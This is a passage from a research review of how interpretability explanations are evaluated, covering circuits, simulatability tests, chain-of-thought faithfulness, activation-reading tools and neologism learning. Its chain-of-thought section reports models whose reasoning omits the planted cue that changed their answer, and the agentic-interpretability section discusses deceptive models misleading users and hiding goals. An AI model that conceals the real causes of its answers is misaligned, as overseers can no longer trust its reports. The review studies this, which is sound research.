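Papers use these words differently. Barez and colleagues call the 80% in the first row sufficiency and the 75% of the margin lost in the second row necessity. They say researchers often consider a circuit faithful only if it has both. Their own completeness measures include the share of inputs on which the circuit has a noticeable effect. They also say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in a behaviour, but they cite no study for this range.

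#### Twelve neurons in three language models

*Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) gives more specific figures for three language models with one to two billion weights each, which is small by current standards. The models answered questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as naming the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands. For each question, Yavuz looked for 12 neurons that did most to shift the model from "Paris" to "France" when their activations were copied over from the simpler question of which country the tower is in.

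In 28 of the 32 cases (88%) where a model had answered correctly and with some confidence, copying the 12 neurons made it prefer the intermediate answer. Copying 12 randomly chosen neurons never did.

The neurons can redirect 88% of the answers, but they could explain a much smaller share of the computation. Copying the same neurons from an unrelated question also typically removed 85–92% of the model's preference for the right answer. Some of the effect therefore comes from disrupting the computation and doesn't depend on information about France. The groups also contain more neurons than necessary. Yavuz tested all 4,096 subsets of each group, and the smallest subset that changed the preferred answer had between one and eight neurons.

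### MIB and AxBench

Researchers can't easily compare circuits that were tested on different tasks. MIB, a benchmark from 2025, provides common tasks for finding the circuit for a behaviour and for finding where a model holds a particular variable, such as the intermediate sum in the addition example. According to Orgad and colleagues, both problems previously lacked a means of comparison. MIB combines faithfulness scores across tasks, which makes it harder to promote a method using only the one behaviour where it works well.

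AxBench, from the same year, tests whether a method can steer a model's output towards a chosen concept. Orgad and colleagues report that prompting and further training often did this better than interpretability methods.

The AxBench result is weak evidence for or against a method's faithfulness. A prompt can steer a model without showing how the model works, and a method can find a real internal concept that is poorly suited to steering. The result is more relevant to the dispute over whether a description of a mechanism has to be useful than to whether any such description is true. MIB comes closer to the model-oriented goal, but its scores depend on interventions, which can go wrong in ways that a benchmark doesn't fix.

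### Incompatible explanations that pass the same test

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* whether only one explanation can pass the tests. They trained networks small enough for a computer to list every candidate explanation. One network, with two hidden layers of three neurons, computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network can compute this in more than one way. It could check that at least one input is true and that they are not both true, or it could check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

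The team tried only two candidate algorithms on this network, and both reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, each at several places. When the team started from circuits instead, it found many that reproduced the network's answers perfectly, and several logical descriptions fitted each circuit's activations equally well.

The problem's small size may partly explain this. Two true-or-false inputs allow only 16 ordered pairs of inputs, and each swap has only two possible outcomes, so a wrong hypothesis will often match by luck. Lucky matches are less likely with sums. But Yavuz cites research that found several faithful circuits with different structures for the same task in a large language model, so non-uniqueness also occurs outside toy networks.

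Yavuz's results show a milder form of it. In 17 of the 28 cases where the 12 neurons changed the preferred answer, they included two non-overlapping subsets that could each change it alone. This was more common when the model's confidence in its answer was lower (13 of 15 cases, against 4 of 13), though Yavuz chose the confidence cutoff after seeing some of the data. The two subsets are compatible, because a model can contain both, but it would be a mistake to present either one as the mechanism.

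#### The replies

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers could stop asking for a unique explanation and accept any that lets them predict or control the model. They also suggest adopting stricter criteria, or requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) doubt that a network has one true division into parts. Biologists explain some things by neurons firing and others by the ion channels that make them fire, and neither level is more real than the other. The best description of a network would likewise depend on its purpose, such as controlling the network's outputs or detecting deception.

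This answer works well when two explanations differ in level of detail or purpose. It doesn't resolve the result of Méloux and colleagues, who held both fixed and still looked for conflicting explanations. A developer who wants to repair the first step of a calculation has to know what that step is. If two accounts have passed every test so far, she needs an input on which they disagree, as the two addition hypotheses do on (4, 5, 7) but not on (4, 5, 6). If no such input exists, she can use either account to predict the results of the swaps she has tested, but she should not call either one the model's algorithm.

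### States the model never enters

Another of Yavuz's experiments shows that an intervention can badly mislead. An even smaller model chose between two options for the capital of a country. Yavuz set the activations of 12 selected neurons to zero, which cut the model's preference for the right answer by 27%. Doing the same to random neurons had almost no effect. The effects of the individual neurons added up to roughly their combined effect, and the same 12 also mattered for reworded questions and new countries. Most readers would take this as strong evidence that the neurons help the model recall capitals.

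Yavuz then replaced their activations with the values they took on other capital questions, which had no effect. The neurons' typical activation was about 2.5 and varied by only about 0.1 between questions. Setting them to zero removed a steady signal that the model relies on regardless of the question, and Yavuz found no evidence that this signal carried information about any particular capital. A comparison with random neurons can't reveal this error, because the selected neurons do matter more than random ones.

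Interchange interventions reduce the risk by using only values that the model has produced itself. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (2026) suggests that this restriction may be more natural for neural networks. It works well in the addition example, where pasting a 9 alongside the base input's 3 creates a state that the network would also reach from the input (4, 5, 3).

Values copied from real runs can still form combinations that never occurred in training. In the invented hospital records, everyone with asthma also has an inhaler, so copying the internal state for asthma into the run of a patient without an inhaler creates such a combination. The result shows how the network responds to that combination, which would matter if such a patient arrived, but it may reveal little about how the network scored the patients in the records.

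### Labels that claim too much

Researchers can correctly identify what a component does but give it the wrong label. Williams and colleagues distinguish the internal state that affects the output from what that state represents, and ask what would make a state represent cats rather than dogs or cat-shaped things. Intervening on the state shows how it affects the output, but the label is a further claim with its own predictions.

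Yavuz's study was prompted by an example from the company Goodfire, which had found 18 neurons in a larger model, Qwen3-32B, and named them the "Lion King" group. The model answered a riddle about the film with "Scar". When Goodfire removed the 18 neurons, the probability of that answer fell to 0.24 and the model said "Simba" instead, while removing 18 random neurons left the probability at 0.91. So the answer depends on these neurons. The name also suggests that they matter for other questions about *The Lion King* and much less for questions about anything else. Yavuz did not test Goodfire's neurons, but in the smaller models, the groups of 12 neurons kept their effect on rewordings of the same question and had much weaker effects on other questions, so a label broader than the question would have been wrong for those groups.

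Barez and colleagues define a measure of this, specificity, as a component's effect on the target behaviour divided by the sum of its effects on that behaviour and a set of control behaviours. Suppose removing a "Lion King" group of neurons lowers the margin by 2.0 on questions about the film and by 1.8 on questions about other films. The group's specificity is 2.0 / (2.0 + 1.8) = 0.53, where 0.5 would mean equal effects on both. The same neurons might have looked highly specific if the controls had been arithmetic questions, so the controls should be the behaviours closest to the target that the label excludes.

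Kowalska and Kwaśnicka explain that one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts because a network has fewer neurons than concepts to represent. A label based on the inputs that activate a neuron most may therefore describe only one of those concepts.

### A framework with five dimensions

Barez and colleagues think part of the problem is that every method has its own measure of success. They propose evaluating all the methods on the same five dimensions.

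| Dimension | Question | Possible measure |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution faithfulness | Do importance scores match the effects of real interventions? | Average gap between score and effect |
| Completeness | How much of the behaviour do the identified parts account for? | Share of inputs on which they have a noticeable effect |
| Stability | Does the finding survive a new random seed, other settings or a rewording? | Agreement between repeated runs |
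| Causal validity | Are the parts necessary, sufficient and specific? | The three scores described above |
| Human interpretability | Can people understand the explanation and use it? | Gain in predicting the model or fixing its errors |

By the first measure, the SHAP list for the hospital network is off by an average of 0.40, half the size of the only effect in the network. The list gave both asthma and the inhaler −0.36, but asthma's real effect was −0.8, a gap of 0.44, and the inhaler's was zero, a gap of 0.36.

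Their protocol starts with a stated behaviour and clear criteria for success. Researchers then choose simple baselines, such as random directions in the activations, and repeat the analysis with different seeds and settings. Finally, they report the results on all five dimensions, along with the failures.

This would protect only partly against the failures above. The necessity test compares the chosen components with random ones, and the misleading neurons in the capitals experiment passed that check. The protocol's swap between inputs is more likely to expose them. Repeated runs may show that a search returns a different circuit each time, but they can't reveal a rival algorithm that nobody has thought of. The framework also lets researchers replace activations with zeros, averages or values from other inputs, so two necessity scores are comparable only if both teams used the same replacement.

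Barez and colleagues concede that their thresholds may lack a theoretical basis, that a full evaluation could require too many resources for large studies, and that a method may do well on factual recall but badly on reasoning. Some of the ratios can also be unreliable. For example, the ratio that measures how much of the difference between two behaviours a swap recovers can be far above 1 or below 0 when the two behaviours are nearly the same.

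The fifth dimension belongs to the human-oriented goal and the other four to the model-oriented one. Barez and colleagues say that a strong method should do well on all five, which is reasonable for a developer who has to understand a fault before she can fix it. But a high score on one dimension shouldn't make up for a low score on another. If a circuit diagram is easy to follow but the circuit preserves only a fifth of the model's behaviour, understanding the diagram leaves most of that behaviour unexplained.

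## Testing whether people can predict the model, and whether its own account helps

Barez and colleagues suggest measuring human interpretability partly by how much better people predict a model once they have an explanation of it. Simulatability is how well someone with an explanation can predict the model's outputs. It falls between the human-oriented and model-oriented goals because researchers test a person's knowledge of the model. If the hospital network gives a patient with asthma a low risk score, someone who predicted a low score is right, even if that score is dangerous.

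Predicting a model well doesn't guarantee good decisions, as the meal study of Buçinca and colleagues showed.

Correct predictions also don't guarantee that the explanation is faithful. Suppose a clinician is told that the hospital network lowers the score of anyone with an inhaler, when it actually lowers the score of anyone with asthma. In the invented records, exactly the same patients have asthma and inhalers, so she would predict every score correctly from the false explanation. Only a patient with one but not the other would reveal the mistake.

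### Forward and counterfactual prediction

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two versions of the test. In forward simulation, a person sees an input and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person sees an input and the model's output, then predicts the output for a changed version of that input. Both versions need a comparison without explanations, because people can often guess a model's output by doing the task themselves.

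Another problem with forward simulation is that an explanation can reveal the output people are asked to predict. LIME, a popular attribution method, approximates the model near one input by a weighted sum, and its display includes the predicted output.

Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, avoided this by explaining some cases and testing people on others. Their 32 undergraduate participants took 39 tests in total. One model classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another predicted whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, the students studied 16 examples with the model's outputs and predicted its outputs for up to 32 new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the model's output for an edited version of each case,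 first without an explanation of the original output and then with one. The model was wrong on half the cases, so students who gave the true answer would do no better than chance.

One review began "Pretty much sucks" but praised "a funny moment or two". The edited version replaced "sucks" with "bothers". LIME listed "funny" and "moment" as the main reasons for the model's positive verdict. The edit kept both words, so a student could infer that the verdict would stay positive. Another method, Anchor, explained a different positive verdict with a rule based on the presence of "bittersweet". The edit changed that word to "teary", so the rule no longer applied and could not be used to predict the model's new verdict.

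Hase and Bansal tested five methods and found statistically significant benefits from two. Without explanations, the students averaged 63% accuracy on reviews and 71% on incomes. LIME raised accuracy on incomes by 11 points (95% interval 2 to 20), and a method that compares each case with a typical example raised accuracy on the counterfactual tests by 10 points (1 to 18). Both results are tentative, because the study made 20 comparisons by breaking its data down by subject and by type of test, and about one comparison in 20 will look significant by chance alone. The students also predicted the same cases twice, so practice may account for some of the improvement. The study had no control group that repeated the test without explanations, so it could not measure this effect.

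The students rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how well it showed the model's reasons. Hase and Bansal found no evidence that higher ratings were associated with better predictions. On the reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −3 and +5 points.

### When the explanation gives away the answer

An explanation leaks when it reveals the model's output directly. For example, "The patient is low-risk because she is stable" lets anyone predict a low score without learning anything about how the network scores patients. In *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020) estimated that even explanations written by people leak about 85% of the time on common-sense questions and 97% on a test of logical inference. They want to know whether an explanation tells the reader anything besides the output, though they do not consider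 leakage a fault in itself.

Their method first checks whether a predictor can name the output from the explanation alone. If it can, the explanation counts as leaking. They then measure how much explanations improve prediction in the leaking and non-leaking groups, and give the groups equal weight:

LAS = ½ (gain on leaking cases + gain on non-leaking cases)

In a hypothetical example, 80 of 100 explanations leak. Without explanations, the predictor gets 48 of the 80 leaking cases right and 12 of the other 20. With explanations, it gets 80 and 10 right. Overall accuracy rises 30 points, from 60% to 90%. But accuracy rises 40 points on the leaking cases and falls 10 points on the rest, and the adjusted score is the average of these two changes, which is only 15 points.

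The adjustment can reverse a conclusion. When Hase, Zhang and their team gave the predictor one system's explanations, it predicted the right output 94% of the time, but the adjusted score was −16 because the explanations that didn't leak tended to mislead it. Leakage also predicted crowd workers' ratings of explanations better than anything else the team measured.

The score only partly corrects for leakage, because the gain on leaking cases still includes whatever the leak contributed. Counterfactual tests handle leakage better. People see the original output whether or not they get the explanation, so an explanation that only repeats that output gives them no new information. But an explanation can still leak the answer to the changed question.

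### Language models as the predictors

Recruiting people is slow, so researchers increasingly use a language model to make the predictions. Hase and colleagues checked their automated predictor by making the predictions themselves in 600 cases. Their results matched the predictor's in 78% of cases on whether the explanation leaked the model's answer, but in fewer than 60% on whether the explanation helped, hurt or made no difference.

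Automated predictors may still rank methods as people do. In *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (2022), predictors trained on model outputs did best with LIME, second best with Anchor and worst with no explanation, the same order as in the undergraduate study. But the size of the benefit was very different. After 1,000 training examples, the predictor with LIME reached 100% accuracy, while people with LIME had reached 82%. The predictor received the explanation of the case it was predicting, so leakage may be partly responsible.

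In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, Hong and Roth (2026) showed 28 volunteers a yes-or-no question and GPT-4's answer, then asked them to predict its answer to a related question. When the volunteers also saw GPT-4's explanation of its first answer, their accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%. With 700 predictions in each round, that is 14 more correct predictions, which may well be chance. Yet their average confidence rose from 3.2 to 4.4 out of 5. One volunteer predicted that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with more dangerous jobs, though that comparison didn't settle how GPT-4 would answer.

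Language models that did the same task gained far more, about 15 points for a stronger model and 30 for a weaker one. These models could decline to answer, so some of the gain may have come from guessing more often. On one set of yes-or-no questions, the weaker model scored only 40.5% without explanations, below the 50% expected from random guessing. People and a language model agreed on only about 60% of the cases they both predicted. Better predictions by a language model are therefore poor evidence that the explanations would help people.

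The explanation may also help for reasons that have little to do with the model it is about. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (Hong and Roth, 2026), GPT-5-mini predicted how three small language models would answer questions about a passage of text, given an explanation of their answer to another question about the same passage. For Llama-3-8B, one of the three, the gains in exact answers were:

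| Explanation | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|
| The model's step-by-step reasoning | 24 points |
| The most influential sentence in the passage, named in a fixed template | 17 points |
| An explanation that the model wrote after answering | 3 points |
| A fluent rewriting of the attribution | 2 points |
| The most influential word, named in a fixed template | 0 points |

About three-quarters of the benefit from Llama's step-by-step reasoning was not specific to Llama, even though that reasoning looks like the best guide to how Llama works. When GPT-5-mini used it to predict the other two models, it still gained 18 points on average. The reasoning brought out facts in the passage that any competent reader might use. One example included the fact that the passage doesn't mention an "Office of Eastern Medicine", which nearly answers the follow-up question about when that office was founded. To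 learn what an explanation reveals about one model, a researcher therefore needs a control in which the predictor uses the same explanation to predict a different model.

### Written reasoning that omits a cause

A language model can give an account of its answer by writing out its reasoning first, known as chain of thought, or by justifying the answer afterwards. Both are just more text from the model, and neither is guaranteed to describe the computation that determined the answer.

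Researchers test a model's written reasoning by adding a cue to a multiple-choice question. They ask the question once without the cue and once with it, for example a note suggesting that the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the cue caused the change, and the researchers check whether the reasoning mentions it. They report the share of switched answers for which it does.

In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic reported such rates in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the cue about 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 about 39%, averaged over several kinds of cue. In most of these cases, someone reading the reasoning would have found an argument for C but no mention of the note that had produced it.

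*From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a language model can give different answers, and different explanations, when it receives the same prompt twice. A single change of answer might therefore have happened without the cue, so researchers need to repeat the test to estimate how much the cue changes the rate of each answer.

The planted-cue test also works less well on newer models. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) argues that stronger models are less easily swayed by planted cues, which leaves researchers few switched answers to study. It quotes Anthropic's statement, in its documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, that the company had no "viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". Ignoring the cue shows that a model is robust to it, but the model's reasoning might still omit whatever does influence its answer. For the same reason,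 the 2025 rates shouldn't be taken as estimates for current models.

Progress on planted cues may not carry over to other causes either. *Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Hase and Potts (2026) on a method that improved results by 35 points on planted cues but by only 2 points on more general benchmark questions.

### Explanations that help prediction anyway

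An auditor may care more about whether a language model's account of itself helps predict what the model will do next than about whether the account is complete. *Self-CTRL* (2026) gives the example of a model whose stated policy is to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". This would be a poor policy, but if the statement is accurate, an auditor can use it to find requests that the model wrongly refuses or wrongly accepts.

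Mayne and colleagues tested 18 language models in this way. The models made yes-or-no judgements from short profiles, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave, and explained them. Five other language models then predicted the judgement on a similar profile, with and without the explanation. The second profile came from the same real dataset and differed in at most two facts. The team measured how much of the possible improvement the explanations achieved:

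NSG = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The normalized simulatability gain is the share of prediction error that the explanations remove. If they raise accuracy from 80% to 86%, they remove 6 of the 20 points of error, a gain of 30%. Explanations helped for all 18 models, with gains of 11% to 37%, or 4 to 11 points of accuracy. Using the models' written reasoning instead of their explanations to the user led to the same conclusion.

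Explanations could also make prediction worse. In 5–15% of cases, depending on the model, all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading the explanation. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a self-driving car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue, explaining that with equal numbers it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the team swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Explanations helped least for such moral dilemmas, with an average score of 6%, compared with 43% for diabetes cases.

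#### Do the models know something about themselves?

Mayne and colleagues also replaced each explanation with one from an unrelated model that had given the same answer. Predictions got slightly worse in every model family. For the GPT-5 family, the score fell from 35.9% to 31.7%, so another model's explanation was almost 90% as useful as the model's own.

They interpret the remaining difference as evidence that models have privileged access to knowledge about themselves. This is possible, but the difference has a simpler explanation. A model that tends to give age a lot of weight may do so both when it judges patients and when it writes about them. Its account will then predict its judgements better than another model's would, even if it never inspects its own computation.

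The test is also weaker evidence of faithfulness than the paper's title suggests. Mayne and colleagues criticise earlier studies for implausible edits, and take their own test cases from real data so that the changes are realistic. But facts that occur together, such as asthma and inhalers in the hospital records, often can't be tested separately with real data. An artificial patient with only one of the two is less realistic, but can reveal that an explanation is false when the real cases would not reveal it.

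#### How both results can hold

A planted-cue test checks whether an account includes one particular cause, while a prediction test measures how useful the account is over a range of cases. An account can be useful and still omit something important. Suppose a model's reasoning accurately describes how it answered a chemistry question, but leaves out that a hint in the prompt tipped it towards C. A reader can use the chemistry to predict the model's answers to many similar questions, but can't tell from the reasoning that its answer would change if the hint were removed.

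Mayne and colleagues varied the facts in a profile and included no such hints, so their tests could not detect this omission. They also tested models with no obvious incentive to misreport their reasons, and they leave open how faithfulness in that setting relates to cases where a model tries to hide its reasoning. An average gain in prediction can justify using explanations to anticipate ordinary behaviour, but an explanation that mentions no bad reason doesn't prove that the model had none.

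### Systems that describe activations in words

A model's own account may leave things out, so another system could read the model's activations and describe what they contain. An activation oracle is a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. A natural-language autoencoder describes an activation in free-form text without needing a question. Researchers also attach written labels to the components that a sparse autoencoder finds, so a user can see which concepts are supposedly active at each word.

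The main objection is that these systems may produce plausible descriptions that aren't faithful to the activations. A system that has learned to write fluent descriptions can write one for any activation, even one it can't interpret, and may base it on what usually fits the surrounding text.

Karvonen, who is also the lead author of the work on activation oracles, and colleagues tested whether the descriptions help with prediction. Their pipeline, CHIVE, searches real conversations for odd behaviour and has an AI agent investigate it by editing the prompt. In one case, the language model Gemma-3-27B gave the wrong output range for a function in a short piece of code. Its answer for a call with 10 and 2 was 2 to 9, when the real range was 2 to 11. It made this error in 26 of 30 attempts. After the agent renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", it made the error in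 1 of 30.

Another agent then predicted whether such edits would change the behaviour. It always saw the conversation, and in some conditions it could also consult one of the three activation-reading tools. None of the tools improved its predictions for either of the two models studied. The result was the same with predictors from three companies, and after another AI system had spent a night trying to improve how the agent used the tools.

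The descriptions did change the agent's predictions. Sometimes they revealed a useful fact, such as an association the model had memorised, but they were about as likely to mislead the agent or miss what mattered. They usually mentioned both the edited part of the prompt and the behaviour, but almost never connected them. For edits that changed the behaviour, the autoencoder's text said that the edited part caused the behaviour only 0.6% of the time.

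This is strong evidence against relying on these tools to predict the effect of an edit. It doesn't show that their descriptions are mostly made up, because even a true description wouldn't help if the conversation already made the same thing obvious. The tools had helped in earlier "auditing games", in which investigators look for a habit that researchers have deliberately trained a model to hide, but those results may not carry over to behaviour that arises naturally. A more direct test of whether a description is made up would be to swap in activations from a different text and check whether the description changes to match them.

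Training a model to predict its own behaviour worked better. Karvonen and colleagues showed models their own conversations, asked whether a given edit would change what they had done, and trained them on the measured results. The models' predictions improved for new behaviours, prompts from a different source and planted cues. Training models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave weaker and more mixed results. Such explanations would be more useful, though, because a model could mention a cause that nobody had thought to ask about.

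### Agentic interpretability

A fixed explanation can't respond to what the reader has misunderstood. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (Kim, Hewitt and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind team that includes Neel Nanda proposes that a language model should teach people about itself, much as a good teacher adapts to a student. They call a method agentic if it meets three conditions:

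- The model takes the initiative, for example by offering a clarification that the user didn't request.
- The explanation develops over several turns of conversation.
- The model keeps track of what the user knows and finds confusing, and uses this to help the user form a better picture of the model.

A chatbot that only answers questions about its output would not qualify. Neither would a model that writes one very thorough explanation, because it would have to guess what the reader already knows. The model's picture of the user doesn't have to be explicit. It might be a memory that the user is new to a subject, or a structured record of what they have understood.

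The paper contrasts this approach with "inspective" methods, which open up the model to examine it. One imagined application is a model trained on the whole history of a software project, including failed experiments, that could identify what a developer has overlooked. Another extends the AlphaZero study of Schut and colleagues with a chess program that could talk. It would determine which ideas a player already understands and introduce an unfamiliar concept in small steps, instead of giving every grandmaster the same puzzles. Kim and colleagues value this understanding for its own sake because they worry that people will otherwise fall further behind the systems they use.

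#### What it gives up

Kim and colleagues accept that conversation is an inefficient way to get a complete explanation. Circuit research aims for a complete and precise account of a mechanism, whereas a conversation covers only the topics that come up. Thousands of users could have satisfying conversations with a model without any of them asking about a rare but dangerous behaviour.

This matters most if the model might be deceptive. The method depends on the model cooperating, and a deceptive model could mislead users more effectively by using its knowledge of their beliefs. Kim and colleagues therefore recommend inspective methods for high-stakes work such as looking for hidden goals. They wrote in 2025 that most advanced models did not consistently show severe, overt deception, and saw this as a chance to learn from models while they were still cooperative.

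They do suggest one use with a model that may be deceptive, and compare the procedure to brain surgery on a patient who is awake and talking. Researchers would change the model's internal states during the conversation and ask it to explain the effects. A deceptive model would have to keep its story consistent with evidence the researchers control. The proposal is untested, and an inconsistent story would be hard to interpret, because an honest model may also be wrong about itself. The paper says that models often don't know why they behave as they do, and its authors hope that the user's questions will help both the user and the model find out.

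#### Why it is hard to evaluate

In an ordinary study, a researcher can show everyone the same explanation, but here each person receives a different one because the user's replies determine what the model says next. Kim and colleagues call this "human-entangled-in-the-loop". If one user learns more than another, the reason may be the method, what the user already knew, a well-chosen question or random variation in the model's replies. Researchers also cannot refine the method by running it repeatedly on stored data, since without a user there is no conversation to score.

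The paper suggests judging the result by what the user can do afterwards. If the aim is to improve the model, researchers can check whether it then behaves more as the user wanted. If the aim is to learn a concept that the model uses, the user can try to predict how the model would apply it to new examples. For instance, after discussing what the model considers a good response, the user would predict which of several new responses it would rate highly. When nobody can query the concept directly, as might be true of a superhuman chess idea, researchers could measure whether the player's results improve.

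Researchers could still use these tests in a controlled trial, assigning people at random to a conversation or to a fixed explanation that takes equally long to read, then comparing their predictions. The trial would estimate the average effect of having a conversation, but it couldn't show which turn produced that effect.

Kim and colleagues propose having language models play the user to save time during development. But people and language models showed low agreement in Hong and Roth's user study, so a simulated student may learn from a conversation that leaves a real one confused, or confident and wrong. In He and colleagues' loan experiment, people who could question a language-model assistant were more likely to give up correct answers when the AI's advice was wrong. That assistant explained another system and did not try to teach, so the result doesn't refute the case for agentic interpretability,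 but a trial of it should test whether users can tell when the model's account of itself is wrong.

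## Extracting a language model's own notion of a good answer

Kim and colleagues suggested that a user could discuss with a model what it considers a good response, then predict which new responses it would rate highly. Hewitt and colleagues had already tried a more direct method, training a new word to stand for a language model's own notion of a good answer so that people could use the word in prompts and study the results.

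### Why human good and machine good need separate names

An answer that a model rates highly is not necessarily good in the ordinary sense, though it is natural to assume so. The label "sentiment neuron" encouraged a similar assumption. To separate the two notions, Hewitt and colleagues write good with a subscript H for the human notion and with a subscript M for the machine's. Machine good is whatever pattern the model's ratings and answers follow, and it may or may not resemble human good.

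A separate name for the model's notion of good could also let users work with the difference between it and the human notion. Suppose machine good matched human good except that it ignored length. A user could then ask for an answer that is machine-good and short, and could easily check whether the result was both.

Hewitt and colleagues accept that existing English words may be enough to explain any concept a model uses, given a long enough description. But they consider such descriptions too cumbersome, as if we had to describe a house every time we wanted to mention one. They also accept that new words do not solve the problem of faithfulness. They would count a word as a success if people can use it to communicate something useful to the model.

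### Training a single word

A language model first converts each word, or piece of a word, into a list of numbers called an embedding. Neologism learning adds one new word to the vocabulary and trains only that word's embedding, so the model behaves exactly as before on any prompt that doesn't contain the new word.

The training data are preference pairs. Each consists of a prompt x that contains the new word w, a chosen answer y_c that the word should produce, and a rejected answer y_r that it should not. Training looks for the embedding E_w that solves

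min over E_w of 𝔼_D[L(x, y_c, y_r)]

where D is the set of training examples, 𝔼_D is the average over them, and L is a loss, a number that falls as the model comes to favour the chosen answers.

In early experiments with a standard loss called DPO, both answers became less likely during training and the model's text degenerated. DPO allows this because it rewards the model as long as the rejected answer loses more probability than the chosen one. Hewitt and colleagues therefore used a variant called APO-up:

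L = −log σ(β(Δ_c − Δ_r)) − log σ(βΔ_c)

Here Δ_c is how much the log probability of the chosen answer has changed since training began, and Δ_r is the same for the rejected answer. The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and β, which they set to 0.2, controls how much the changes count. At the start both changes are zero and each term equals 0.69. If Δ_c is −1 and Δ_r is −5, the first term improves to 0.37 even though both answers have become less likely, but the second term worsens to 0.80 and so discourages this. (The signs follow Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*. Hewitt and colleagues print a plus where their own description of the loss calls for a minus.)

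The team first used the method to teach a model human concepts. Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, never reached the requested length when the researchers asked for 400–600 or 600–1,000 words. It reached it much more often with a new word trained on answers of the right length. Another new word made its answers more varied. When Gemma guessed a number from 1 to 9, it chose 5 or 7 so often that even 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen target, and the new word raised that chance considerably. The researchers could check both results by counting words or guesses, but they have no such external measure for machine good.

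### The machine-good experiment

The experiment used Gemma 2B and LIMA, a public collection of varied instructions.

1. Gemma wrote seven answers to each of 50 instructions.
2. Gemma rated every answer from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The scoring prompt asked how good the response was and told Gemma to discuss its thoughts before giving a number.
3. For each instruction, the highest-rated answer became the chosen one and the lowest-rated became the rejected one. The researchers dropped any instruction for which all seven ratings were the same, so they had at most 50 pairs.
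4. They added a sentence to each instruction asking for a response "you think is" followed by the new word, and trained its embedding. The embedding started as a copy of the one for "ensure", so the word did not inherit its meaning from the English word "good".
5. They asked for answers that were "extremely" machine-good and "extremely not" machine-good, collected 50 of each, and had Gemma rate them.

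Gemma gave the "extremely" good answers an average score of 3.8 and the "extremely not" good ones 3.2. The training prompts contained neither "extremely" nor "not", so Gemma had combined the new word with ordinary English without having been trained on such combinations.

Hewitt and colleagues do not report how much the ratings varied. If the standard deviation of the ratings was one point or less, the standard error of the difference would be at most 0.2, so a gap of 0.6 would be unlikely to arise by chance.

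It is less clear which of the two prompts produced the gap. Gemma tends strongly to give a 4, so an average of 3.8 is slightly below its usual rating. The paper gives no average for answers to the plain instructions, or for answers to a prompt that asks in ordinary English for an "extremely good" response. Without these comparisons, we can't tell whether the new word ever improved an answer by Gemma's own standard. The gap may have come entirely from the "extremely not" prompt lowering the ratings.

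Refusals could explain much of such a drop. They were often the lowest-rated of Gemma's answers, so many of the rejected answers in training were probably refusals. Asked for a tiramisu recipe that was "extremely not" machine-good, Gemma declined, saying it could not provide unsafe recipes. If ordinary answers averaged 3.8 and refusals 1.8, for example, a set of "extremely not" answers containing 30% refusals would average 3.2. The word would then have captured little more than the difference between answering and refusing. Hewitt and colleagues describe the "extremely" good recipe as effusive and rich in language, but the part they print is mostly a list of ingredients.

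Gemma also tended to give low ratings to answers that disputed a question's premise, even when the objection was justified. When someone asked why the stock market wasn't "dropping like a stone" after so much bad news, an answer that called the premise incorrect got a 3, while one that said correlation does not imply causation and listed other factors got a 4. This may be the most useful finding, because it means Gemma may penalise justified corrections when people use it as a judge. But the researchers could see this in the ratings before they trained any word.

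#### One model in three roles

Gemma wrote the answers, chose the training pairs and rated the results. The experiment shows that Gemma is fairly consistent, since a word trained on its ratings of some answers shifts its ratings of others. This is informative because a model's ability to rate answers need not match its ability to write them. But the experiment can't show that machine-good answers are good, or even that another model would prefer them. If Gemma had given top marks to every answer that mentioned cheese, the same procedure could have produced a word for mentioning cheese, and it would have counted as a success by Gemma's ratings.

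The result also provides little information about Gemma's internal computation. Adding the word to a prompt changes Gemma's answers, but nobody traced this effect through the network's layers or compared it with what happens inside Gemma when it rates an answer. This embedding works, but others might work as well for different reasons.

### Asking the model what the word means

In a later paper, *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model can explain such a word. They used a newer model, Gemma-3-4B, and seven concepts that people had chosen, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers. For each concept, they trained a word on 2,100 examples that a stronger language model had written for this purpose. They then asked Gemma for synonyms or a description of the word, which they call self-verbalization. The training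 examples contained no descriptions of the word, so Gemma had to describe in English a behavior it had only learned to produce.

A fluent description may have nothing to do with the word's actual effect, so the team checks it by plug-in evaluation. They remove the new word from the prompt, put the description in its place and measure whether the answers change in the same way:

gap closed = (score with the word or description − default score) / (score of the training examples − default score)

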